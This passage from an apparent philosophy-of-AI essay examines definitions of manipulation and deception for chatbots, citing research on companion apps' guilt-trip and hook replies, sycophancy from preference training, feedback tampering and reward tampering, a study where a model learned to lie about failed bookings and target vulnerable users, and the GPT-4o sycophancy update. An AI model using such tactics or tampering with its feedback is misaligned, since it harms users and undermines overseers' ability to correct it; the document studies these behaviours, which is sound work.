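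Many cases meet the definitions of both manipulation and deception. Suppose a booking chatbot receives reward for every sale and tells a customer that only one room is left at this price, when there are forty. She books immediately, which would be the right thing to do if the message were true. The message is false, so the chatbot has deceived her. It has also manipulated her, because she acted on a false belief.

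Manipulation can also work through true statements. Carroll and colleagues note that someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can tell you about real recent crashes. Suppose a travel chatbot receives reward for selling train tickets. It describes three real crashes to a customer, who cancels her flight and takes the train. If she switched because she concluded that flying had become dangerous, the chatbot also deceived her, even though every word was accurate. The 2021 definition of deception requires X to be false, and X is what the signal means to her, which may be more than the words say.

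But perhaps she knows the statistics and still believes her flight would be very safe. The reports have left her picturing wreckage, and she is too afraid to go to the airport. In that case she has drawn no false conclusion, so there is no deception. This is still manipulation, because her fear is out of proportion to the danger, both objectively and by her own standard, and the chatbot gains from it.

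The two definitions also differ on silence. The original biological definition of deception excluded the withholding of signals because most of the animals studied, such as rivals in a fight, have no reason to expect cooperation. Kenton and colleagues included it because people should be able to expect cooperation from an AI system. The same argument seems to apply to manipulation, but the definition of manipulation requires only that the human "registers something" and does not mention withholding.

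This gap makes little difference in an ordinary conversation. If an investment chatbot describes a fund accurately but omits the exit fee, the customer registers the description and buys, falsely believing that she can leave for free. The gap matters when the agent says nothing at all. Suppose an assistant that is supposed to warn a customer about suspicious payments sends no warning, and she relies on its silence and does nothing. The definition of deception can cover this case, but the definition of manipulation covers it only if noticing the absence of a message counts as registering something. Adding the deception definition's words about withholding to the definition of manipulation would remove the doubt.

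Even then, an evaluator can't tell from a transcript alone whether withholding information was deceptive, because that depends on what users can reasonably expect of the product. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, distinguishes deceiving people from keeping them in the dark, which may leave them ignorant rather than mistaken. He quotes Thomas Carson's view that withholding information can be deceptive if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. The payment assistant has such an obligation, but a chatbot that recommends films probably has no duty to mention that a rival service is cheaper.

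### Deception that is not manipulation

Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Under the 2021 definitions this is nearly right, because people who act as if X were true usually believe X, and a false belief is a faulty mental state. However, the definition of deception is based only on how the human responds and doesn't require her to believe anything.

Suppose a shopping chatbot falsely tells a user that there is a security problem with her account. She thinks this is probably nonsense, but she opens the app to check because it takes ten seconds, and the visit earns the chatbot reward. This is deception, because the message is false and her response would be appropriate if it were true. But she didn't believe the message, she weighed the matter sensibly, and the chatbot didn't pressure her. Her slight suspicion of a problem could still count as a faulty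 mental state if it was higher than it should have been. Otherwise, the case does not meet the definition of manipulation, and a developer who tested only for manipulation could miss it.

Cohen also argues that manipulation and deception overlap only partly, but he distinguishes them differently. In one of his examples, a drug company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers come to believe, falsely, that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. Cohen calls this manipulation but not deception, since a pill's colour isn't a claim that could be true or false.

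The 2021 definition of deception could cover a similar case, because it doesn't require a statement. A chatbot's equivalent of the blue pill is a confident tone. The tone isn't an explicit claim about accuracy, but users may rely on an answer as if the confidence meant it was correct. If the answer is unreliable and their reliance raises the reward, the chatbot has deceived them in Kenton and colleagues' functional sense.

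### Pressure and its border with coercion

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early philosophical account of manipulation as pressure in a 1986 book on informed consent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. In their example, a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that taking it is best, but agrees because this seems likely to improve the relationship with the doctor. The doctor has not persuaded the patient with reasons or made refusal overwhelmingly difficult, so the case falls between rational persuasion and coercion, where Faden, Beauchamp and King place manipulation.

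Philosophers distinguish manipulation from coercion in different ways. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver argue that coercion involves incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them. Carroll and colleagues use Allen Wood's definition, in which coercion leaves the target only one acceptable choice. They add that coercion leaves the target's decision-making intact and relies on the target to choose that option rationally.

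The 2021 clause has no such upper limit. It requires only that the human face "a cost from the agent for not doing what the agent says". If a chatbot threatened to send a user's private messages to her employer, most philosophers would call the threat coercion, but the clause counts it as manipulation. That is acceptable in a definition meant to catch unwanted influence of any kind, though it erases a distinction that many accounts treat as basic. The clause has no lower limit either. A help-desk chatbot that won't continue until a customer confirms her identity also imposes a cost for not doing what it says, and if her compliance raised its reward, this routine check would count as manipulation.

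A system that can only produce text has few ways to penalize a user. It can stop helping, withdraw its company or make the conversation unpleasant. Many of its threats would be bluffs. If a companion chatbot tells Dana that it won't speak to her tomorrow, it will most likely answer as soon as she writes. Dana then falsely believes that she faces a penalty, so the case belongs under faulty mental states and is also deceptive.

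The words "from the agent" also exclude one of the paper's own examples, a version of peer pressure in which the agent suggests that the human's friends would disapprove of her choice. Any penalty would come from the friends. When teenagers pressure a classmate to smoke, he fears the disapproval of the same people who are pressuring him, but a chatbot is usually only reporting or inventing what other people think. If it invents their disapproval, the user has a false belief. If the report is true and she gives it reasonable weight, none of the three causes is clearly present.

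The table below compares the seven tactics with the three causes. Here, "bypassed" means, in Joseph Raz's broad sense, that something other than a reason decides the matter.

| Tactic | Deliberation bypassed | Faulty mental state | Cost from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charm | Yes, if the wish to please decides the matter | Only if the praise misleads or gets too much weight | No |
| Guilt trip | Yes | Yes, if the guilt is unwarranted | Doubtful, unless the guilt itself counts as a cost |
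| Negging | Yes | Yes, if the low self-opinion is unwarranted | No |
| Peer pressure | Unclear | Only if the disapproval is invented or gets too much weight | No, it comes from the friends |
| Gaslighting | Yes, because the user stops judging for herself | Yes, unwarranted self-doubt | No |
| Threat to withdraw | No | Only if the threat is a bluff | Yes, if the threat is real |
| Playing on fears | Yes | Yes, if the fear exceeds the danger | No |

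Peer pressure fits the definition worst, and charm fits it only slightly better. In an example from Cohen, Dan is too lazy to do a maths problem, so he claims it is too hard for him and tells his friend John that John will solve it in no time. John knows he is vain about his ability and sees what Dan is doing, but does the problem anyway. If John really is good at maths, the praise is true, and Dan has not threatened him. This counts as manipulation only if pride bypassed John's deliberation or got too much weight in it. The answer therefore depends on the vaguest parts of the definition, which is a drawback for anyone studying chatbots that flatter their users.

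### What the three causes have in common

The word "or" lets the 2021 definition cover both lies and threats, but the definition doesn't explain why both count as manipulation. An evaluator has no principle for judging a tactic that isn't among the seven listed.

Noggle's solution is that all manipulation induces a mistake, a view he set out in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) and developed in a 2025 book. In trickery the mistake is adopting a faulty mental state, while in pressure it is *akrasia*, or acting against one's own better judgement, as when someone who has resolved to stop drinking accepts another glass. Noggle holds that manipulative pressure works only when the target acts akratically.

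Suppose the threat to Dana is real. If she thinks sleep matters more than the chatbot's company but stays because she can't bear the prospect of silence tomorrow, she makes a mistake by her own standard. But she might calmly decide that keeping her companion is worth half an hour. On Noggle's account, the chatbot has then not manipulated her, because she has made no mistake. Under the 2021 definition, both cases are manipulation.

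Without the manipulator's attempt, his account would suit an intent-free definition quite well, because the target is the one who makes the mistake. Instead of three causes, the definition could require only that the human's response result from a mistake the agent induced. This would also exclude the help desk's identity check, since a customer who confirms who she is makes no mistake.

However, some pressure seems manipulative even though the target chooses well. Cohen retells a case of Barnhill's in which two parents have agreed to decide about holidays between themselves. One wants to go camping and the other doesn't. During the discussion, the first asks the children who wants to go camping, and they cheer. The reluctant parent now judges, correctly, that going is better than disappointing them. This parent makes no mistake and does not act against better judgement, but Cohen considers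 the case a paradigm of manipulation.

Noggle could answer that the first parent has manoeuvred the second by changing the situation. In 1996 he set such cases aside, comparing them to herding cattle and manipulation to riding a horse. But a threat to withdraw also changes the target's situation, so this answer risks excluding the pressure that the appeal to akrasia was introduced to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions whether Noggle's claim about akrasia will prove convincing, citing Cohen's 2025 book.

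Cohen himself thinks that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions defines manipulation. He treats it as a *cluster concept*, which applies to cases according to how closely they resemble the clearest examples. The metaphor of operating a person as if she were a mechanism unites the cluster. It fits better the more an influence acts on the target's mind, exploits her psychological vulnerabilities, lacks transparency, has effects she doesn't want and departs from what people would expect in the situation. His list of features also includes an intention to influence her in a mechanical way. These features occur in different combinations and most come in degrees, so no sharp boundary separates manipulation from other influence.

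On Cohen's account, no single feature is necessary for manipulation, so a chatbot without intentions could still be fairly similar to the clearest cases of manipulation. Evaluators could score it on the features other than intention. But a developer who wants to penalise manipulative replies during training has to choose a threshold, and Cohen's account implies that any threshold will be partly arbitrary.

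The dispute is still open. De Marco and Davies announced in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert* a special issue for September 2026 in which Noggle and Cohen reply to each other. Comments from four other philosophers are to follow in March 2027.

The lack of unity may not matter much in practice. Barnhill has suggested that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition is often less important than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is objectionable. The 2021 list can serve this purpose if evaluators record which cause they found, because the remedy depends on the cause, such as correcting a false claim or removing a threat. The list still has to include the causes that operate in real conversations, and the best evidence on those comes from companion chatbots.

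### How companion chatbots answer a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion chatbots write when a user tries to leave. They first found that users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations across three sets of real conversations, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

The researchers then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app's chatbot and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies per app, and two of the researchers classified each reply by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative by their criteria, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. The most common tactic, in about a third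 of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

To test whether these tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six scripted replies, five of them based on the audit, and could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average further time (seconds) | Average further messages |
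|---|---|---|
| Neutral: a friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.23 |
| Neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 |
| Demand for an answer: "You're just going to leave?" | 55 | 1.46 |
| Restraint: the chatbot "grabs" the user's arm and forbids leaving | 63 | 1.59 |
| Hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 |

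All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. Another experiment with 1,160 people found that the hook worked equally well after five or fifteen minutes of conversation, so it did not depend on a long acquaintance.

The participants' reasons for staying do not fit the 2021 causes neatly. De Freitas and colleagues asked them about guilt, anger, curiosity and enjoyment, and tested which statistically accounted for the extra engagement. Enjoyment did not, and neither did guilt, even after the reply that begged them to stay. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words after every manipulative reply, and curiosity explained much of the hook's success. Participants rated their feelings after the conversation, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence that the replies worked. Guilt may also matter more to someone like Dana, who has talked to the same companion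 for months, than to people who started talking to a chatbot 15 minutes earlier.

Anger is a difficult case for the definition. When the chatbot wrote that it was grabbing them, some participants replied with messages such as "Are you threatening me?" Their anger was arguably an appropriate reaction, so it was not a faulty mental state. They faced no penalty either, because the grab was only text and a prominent button let them end the conversation. If their deliberation was not bypassed, clause 2b does not cover their extra messages, even though the chatbot's reply that provoked those messages is a crude attempt at manipulation. Noggle's account handles the case little better unless answering the chatbot was a mistake.

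Many others were being polite. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had written at least one more message. Participants restated their intention to leave in 75.4% of these conversations and answered courteously in 42.8%. One participant offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Courtesy towards a chatbot could count as faulty by an objective standard, since people don't owe chatbots courtesy, but those who believe in being polite to everything that talks to them would disagree.

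The hook shows why it can be hard to separate true statements from false ones. A user has a reason to stay if the chatbot has something worth hearing. In the experiment the sentence was scripted, so presumably no message was waiting. If so, anyone who expected one had a false belief, and the hook was deceptive as well as manipulative. It was also the tactic people minded least. When another 1,137 people each read one of the replies, they rated the hook as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it. A later summary of the research, in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), reports that people who perceived manipulative intent were less likely to stay out of curiosity. Users' beliefs about a chatbot's intentions can therefore change how well a tactic works, even if the chatbot has none.

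The audit could not establish whether the commercial chatbots met the benefit condition. The companies that run them earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they gain from longer conversations, but De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the replies came from training for engagement, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning.

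## The benefit condition that takes the place of intent

Unlike outside auditors, the companies that run companion chatbots know what they rewarded during training. Kenton and colleagues use this knowledge in clause 2a, because a developer who chose the agent's objective can often calculate whether a user's response benefits the agent.

Definitions of manipulation between people don't usually include a benefit condition, since it is not always clear what a human manipulator gains. Biologists who study deceptive signals face a similar difficulty, because they measure an animal's benefit by its evolutionary fitness, which is hard to observe.

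The benefit condition partly fills the role that intent has in other definitions. People tend to excuse someone who makes a friend feel guilty by accident. Kenton and colleagues likewise separate manipulation that the objective rewards from unrewarded mistakes, but for a practical reason. Mistakes have many causes, including chance, and developers may never eliminate them all, but a developer who finds that guilt trips raise the reward can change the reward.

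### Two ways to measure benefit

The simpler measure is the training objective. A response benefits the agent if it raises the reward or lowers the loss. An evaluator needs the reward function and an estimate of what the reward would have been without the response. Suppose Dana's companion chatbot gets one point for each message she writes, and she writes 40 in the half hour after the guilt trip. She would otherwise have gone to bed, so the benefit is 40 points.

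Once training is over, it makes more sense to say that a response benefits the agent if the training objective would have rewarded it, even if the agent receives no reward. Companies often release a fixed version of a chatbot, which receives no reward however long Dana stays. If "benefit" meant reward actually received, nothing that such a chatbot did after its release could be manipulation.

Kenton and colleagues also allow evaluators to measure benefit by the learned objective, the goal that the trained model itself pursues. An evaluator has to infer this goal from the model's behaviour in situations unlike its training. Suppose a company rewards a chatbot for high ratings, and the longest conversations in training happened to get the highest ratings. The chatbot may have come to pursue long conversations instead. An evaluator could test it on users who say they are in a hurry and give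 bad ratings when it delays them. If it delays them anyway, that is some evidence that it pursues long conversations. A guilt trip that made such a user stay and then leave a bad rating would benefit the agent by its learned objective but not by its training objective.

Such evidence will rarely be conclusive. The chatbot might ask one more question out of habit rather than in pursuit of a goal, and its behavior would look the same. Working out what a model pursues is also similar to working out what it intends, which the definition was meant to avoid. The training objective is therefore the better default for an intent-free definition, although it misses models that have learned to pursue something their developers never rewarded.

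### A path through the user's state

To find out whether an objective rewards influence over people, Kenton and colleagues suggest drawing a *causal influence diagram*. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define it as a network of arrows that shows what affects what when an agent makes a decision. It has three kinds of node: the agent's decisions, the quantity the agent optimises (its "utility"), and everything else that matters. A small one for a chatbot that learns from ratings looks like this:

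```
[ Message ]  →  ( User's state )  →  < Rating >
```

The square brackets mark the decision, and the angle brackets mark the utility. The user's state includes her mood and beliefs. A fuller diagram would add other paths to the rating, such as one that depends on whether the code in the message runs.

Everitt and colleagues call an incentive to control something like the user's state an *instrumental control incentive* and define it with a thought experiment. Take the message that is best for the agent, but imagine that the user's state were what some other message, *d*, would have produced. If *U* is the reward and *X* the user's state, the agent has the incentive when

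E[*U* with *X* as *d* would have made it] ≠ E[*U*]

for some *d*, whichever optimal way of choosing messages the agent follows. E stands for the expected value, given what the agent knows when it writes.

They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to the utility through the variable. A side effect that doesn't influence the utility therefore creates no incentive. For example, if a tutoring system is rewarded only for exam results, and boredom doesn't affect those results, the system has no incentive to bore its pupils, even if its best lessons are dull.

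A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, because an arrow means that one thing may affect another, and the actual effect could be zero. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) warn in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can establish that an agent has no reason to influence something, but never that it has one. Diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is, and the person drawing the diagram must already know the causal links.

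They are most useful for redesigning a system so that the path disappears. *Agent Incentives* uses the example of a recommender system that is rewarded for clicks. Posts change the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may get more reward by making users more emotional and therefore easier to predict. The designers could instead reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions would then not increase the system's reward, provided that the predictions don't already include the effect of earlier posts.

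A system can have an incentive to control the user's state without having an incentive to manipulate. For example, a chatbot that explains a tax form well gets good ratings by changing what the user believes.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan. Users approve of a frank reply 60% of the time and a flattering one 80% of the time. The chatbot gets a reward of 1 for approval and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.6 for frankness and 0.8 for flattery. Suppose the whole difference comes from the user's mood. If the flattering reply had left users in the same mood as a frank one, the expected reward would have been 0.6 instead of 0.8. The chatbot therefore has an incentive to control the user's mood.

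Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how far training would push it. ("RLHF" is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on people's judgements.) They assume an idealised training process that raises the reward but charges the model for moving away from its original behaviour. In this example, such training multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by e^(β × 0.2), where 0.2 is the difference in reward and β is the strength of the training. If the chatbot originally flatters 10% of the time, the results are:

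| Strength of training (β) | Flattering replies | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 62% |
| 5 | 23% | 65% |
| 10 | 45% | 69% |
| 20 | 86% | 77% |

A developer who watched only the last column would think the chatbot was improving. The effect also depends on how the original model behaved. If it never flattered anyone, the idealised training would have no flattery to multiply, and the model would stay frank.

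### Feedback tampering

Kenton and colleagues' main worry is feedback tampering. It is most dangerous when the agent talks to the person who rates it, because language is a good tool for changing someone's judgement. An agent that persuades its overseers to widen its access meets the benefit condition only if that access would serve its objective.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* describes feedback tampering more exactly, as influence over the process that trains or updates a reward function. In its main example, an agent in a grid world is supposed to gather diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The user will correct the mistake if the agent walks past. The agent can also step on two tiles that set the rewards for rocks and diamonds. If it maximises the reward it observes, it will use the tiles to make sure both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, then gather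 both.

A chatbot could do something similar by convincing a rater that confident answers are better than hedged ones. It would get a higher rating for its current answer, and if the company used her ratings to train a reward model, later confident answers would score better too.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with a reward function from exploiting a flaw in it without changing it. Flattery can do either. If a rater has always liked praise, a chatbot that flatters her is exploiting an existing flaw. But if the praise keeps her from noticing the flaws in a business plan, the chatbot has tampered with the judgement that was supposed to guide it.

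They propose several remedies. One is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, as if later feedback would not change its goals. The agent then gains nothing by influencing the feedback. But if it does take future changes into account, it has a reason to keep its current reward function and may avoid correction. Another is to have the agent treat feedback as evidence about what the user wants, which makes misleading feedback worthless to it. The designers must then specify in advance how feedback relates to people's wishes, and if they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction. A third rewards the agent according to the feedback it would have received had it followed a fixed, harmless policy, so it must predict a conversation that never took place. Kenton and colleagues consider all of these hard to implement or risky for the user's ability to correct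 the agent.

Their own, simpler suggestion is to have one person talk to the agent and another evaluate it. This removes the arrow from the user's state to the reward but adds one from the evaluator's state, so the agent could still learn to write transcripts that fool evaluators. But it would have trouble tailoring them, since it usually has no information about the evaluator. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a reward model rewards agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, partly because she is likely to believe the mistake in her own question.

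### A model that only predicts text

The benefit condition works less well for a model that has only learned to predict text. Its loss depends only on stored text, so nothing a user does later can lower it. But web text contains plenty of flattery and guilt trips, and a model that imitates it well will sometimes produce them. If Dana stayed up because such a model made her feel guilty, clauses 1 and 2b would hold but 2a would not, so the guilt trip would count as an error.

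Carroll and colleagues object that evaluators often cannot judge a system by its objective alone, because the problem can come from the training data. A model may produce a guilt trip whenever a conversation resembles those in which people wrote guilt trips, so the error isn't random. Kenton and colleagues wanted the benefit condition to capture systematic manipulation, but manipulation can be systematic without being rewarded.

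Imitation may account for much of the flattery in chatbots. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs, in three families of open models. Developers first train such models to predict text, then fine-tune them to imitate example answers, and finally train them on preferences between answers. The researchers ran three tests of sycophancy after each stage. Before preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

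In one test, the researchers disputed models' correct answers to mathematical and medical questions. Models in all three families abandoned those answers most often when they had been trained only to predict text. Another test measured agreement with users' opinions. One family's score rose from 80% after fine-tuning on examples to 94% in its final version, and most of that rise came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a computer can check. So later training can have a large effect even when it doesn't involve users' approval.

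These were small models, and sycophancy isn't manipulation until someone responds to it. The example answers may also reflect an earlier reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company fine-tunes its models on ideal responses written by humans or existing models. If an older model learned to flatter from users' approval and a new one is trained on its answers, users can't lower the new model's loss, but their approval still helps explain why it flatters.

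A user's response might also lower the loss of a later model. If a chatbot makes its users more predictable and the company trains a successor on their conversations, the users' text will be easier to predict. Kenton and colleagues discuss self-fulfilling prophecies of this sort. But ordinary training on stored text does not push a model towards such prophecies, because the text is already fixed.

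### A guilt trip by chance

A single accident can also satisfy the benefit condition. During training on rewards, a model tries varied replies, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Suppose a companion chatbot produces a guilt trip once, through an unlikely series of random word choices, and the user stays. Her further messages raise the reward, so clause 2a holds and the guilt trip counts as manipulation, even though the reward came afterwards and cannot have caused it.

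Kenton and colleagues wanted to exclude errors due to chance, but their wording includes this error because it happened to benefit the agent. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that even a model with random initial settings could, with extremely low probability, behave in a highly manipulative way. They conclude that manipulation does not require an incentive, though they expect incentives to produce a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

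Accidents also matter because training can reinforce them. If the algorithm reinforces the guilt trip, the chatbot becomes slightly more likely to produce it again. After enough repetitions, the guilt trip is a learned tactic, even though its wording may be the same as when it was an accident.

### An assistant rewarded for approval

If a company rewards an assistant whenever users approve of its replies, almost every pleased response benefits the assistant. A user who approves of a correct diagnosis of her computer problem satisfies clause 2a just as well as one who enjoys false praise. Clause 2a then excludes hardly anything, so whether a reply counts as manipulation depends almost entirely on clause 2b, which uses the vague terms "bypassed" and "faulty".

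In the invented example, 80 of 100 users approve of the flattering reply, and 60 would have approved of the frank one. So between 20 and 40 of the 80 approvals depended on the flattery, and the rest would have come anyway. Under clause 2a, all 80 count as benefits unless the evaluator compares them with the approvals a frank reply would have received.

Real preference data are similarly mixed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human judgements about pairs of replies. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. Ties were the most common result in all three.

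Much of this preference was harmless, because the user was right. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, the difference was 14.2 points for correct factual claims and 23.4 points for invalid claims about moral or personal matters. In Community Alignment, a dataset collected in five countries to capture diverse values, people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such invalid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even warranted approval may teach a model that agreement in general earns reward. An evaluator who looks only at the benefit cannot tell agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one, because the reward looks the same.

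### Benefit without explanation

These difficulties all arise because clause 2a requires that the human's response benefit the agent, but does not require that this benefit explain why the agent sent the message.

A stricter clause could require both, so that a message counts only if the agent sends messages of that kind because the responses they produce raised its reward in training. This would exclude the accidental guilt trip but include its later repetitions. For the assistant rewarded for approval, it would include the flattery that training had made more frequent, but not the correct diagnosis that the model would have given anyway. It would also include flattery that a new model copied from an older one, if the clause counted rewards to the older model.

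Developers could test the stricter clause by training one copy of a model with the reward and another without it, then counting the guilt trips from each. Outsiders could rarely run this test. The stricter clause would also exempt a model that imitates manipulative web text, even though that model may harm Dana just as much. A developer who wants to protect users should therefore look for the three causes in clause 2b whether or not the reward explains them. The explanation matters when the developer chooses a remedy, because changing the reward won't help if the guilt trips come from the data.

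### Learning to target vulnerable users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment in which the reward clearly did explain the manipulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model that behaved well in most of their tests. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

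In the four settings, users asked the chatbot for something like therapy, help with a booking, advice about a risky action, or its views on politics. In the therapy setting, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement. In the booking setting, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded when the booking tool had returned an error that users couldn't see. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the model found them only by random sampling. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

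The researchers then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave the others sound advice. Whether a response benefits the agent can therefore depend on the user, since the same encouragement earned a thumbs up from some users and a thumbs down from others. An evaluator who averaged over all users would have concluded that the chatbot behaved well.

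The safeguards had limited success. The researchers mixed in data from ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests had often failed to detect the problem. The researchers also had another model remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and instead began talking users out of booking, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

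That last result shows that fixing manipulation one tactic at a time can fail. The filter penalised a particular lie, but users still disliked hearing about errors, so the model found another way to avoid mentioning them. The experiment involved no real people, and the researchers admit that the risky-advice setting was unrealistic. It shows that this kind of feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often commercial training does so.

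### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem reached the public on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. By OpenAI's account, it tried to please users by flattering them and by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

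In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it added that the update had introduced a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

To see how that might happen, suppose the total reward is a weighted average of accuracy and approval, with invented scores. A frank reply scores 1 for accuracy and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.8 for both. If approval counts for 40% of the total, the frank reply earns more, 0.84 to 0.80. If it counts for 60%, the flattering reply earns more, 0.80 to 0.76, even though the users and the replies are the same. An evaluator therefore needs to know both the signals and their weights to decide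 whether a pleased user benefits the agent overall.

OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and followed the users' judgment. Their approval was poor evidence that the model was safe, because a model that learns to win approval will look good on any test that measures approval.

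The episode does not clearly show that ratings cause manipulation, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users come to regret a flattering answer, but a model that optimises over a longer period also has more opportunities to influence them, as Carroll and colleagues had pointed out two years earlier.

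### Newer evidence on approval

Evidence from a commercial chatbot suggests that people sometimes approve of influence that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could lead users to form distorted beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

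In a separate set of conversations that users had submitted with feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three got a thumbs up more often than average. Some users had sent messages that the chatbot drafted for them and regretted it at once, writing things like "it wasn't me". A rating given before the message was sent would not have recorded that regret. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes scored the riskier reply higher, so it did not reliably discourage such replies. But the people who submit feedback may be unusual, and some may want to defer to the chatbot.

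Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor agreement with the user. They took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored all of these with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose with the number of replies on those questions and fell on the others.

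Training on approval can make a model more sycophantic about some questions and less so about others, so the average effect depends on the mix of questions. This may explain why preference training raised sycophancy in fewer than half of the comparisons by Yang and colleagues. A developer who checks the benefit condition therefore has to do so separately for each type of question and user.

Automated graders can also make a model more likely to agree inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with scores from another model, whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The small model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the grader's instructions played those values down. The researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to have this effect. When values were chosen at random, some increased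 inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

Placing a matching profile of the user directly before her message produced a larger change without any training, raising inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. The training objectives were the same with and without the profile, so an evaluator who examined only the objectives would have missed the difference.

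## Whether manipulation needs intent

A developer who checks the benefit condition can learn whether guilt trips raised a chatbot's reward, but not whether the chatbot meant to make anyone feel guilty. Many philosophers would consider that intent essential. Gregory Whitfield's definition, one of those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes manipulation as an "intentional attempt" to change what someone wants or does. Kligman and Culver write of pressure that someone applies "in a deliberate and calculated way".

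### The case for requiring it

A definition of manipulation that doesn't require intent may include influences that nobody would call manipulation. Cardiff University's short essay *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) gives the example of Daniel, who is three months sober and has recently left a relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner, he sees a stranger who looks very much like his former partner, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. Seeing her changes what he wants without any reasoning on his part, but she has not manipulated him.

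The benefit condition seems to exclude this case because the stranger gains nothing, but it would not exclude her if she owned the restaurant. If Daniel then ordered a bottle of wine, she would profit from a desire that bypassed his deliberation. The 2021 definition, if it applied to people, would count this as manipulation, although she only walked past his table. Requiring intent is the simplest way to exclude her.

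### Baron's reckless manipulator and Joan's gifts

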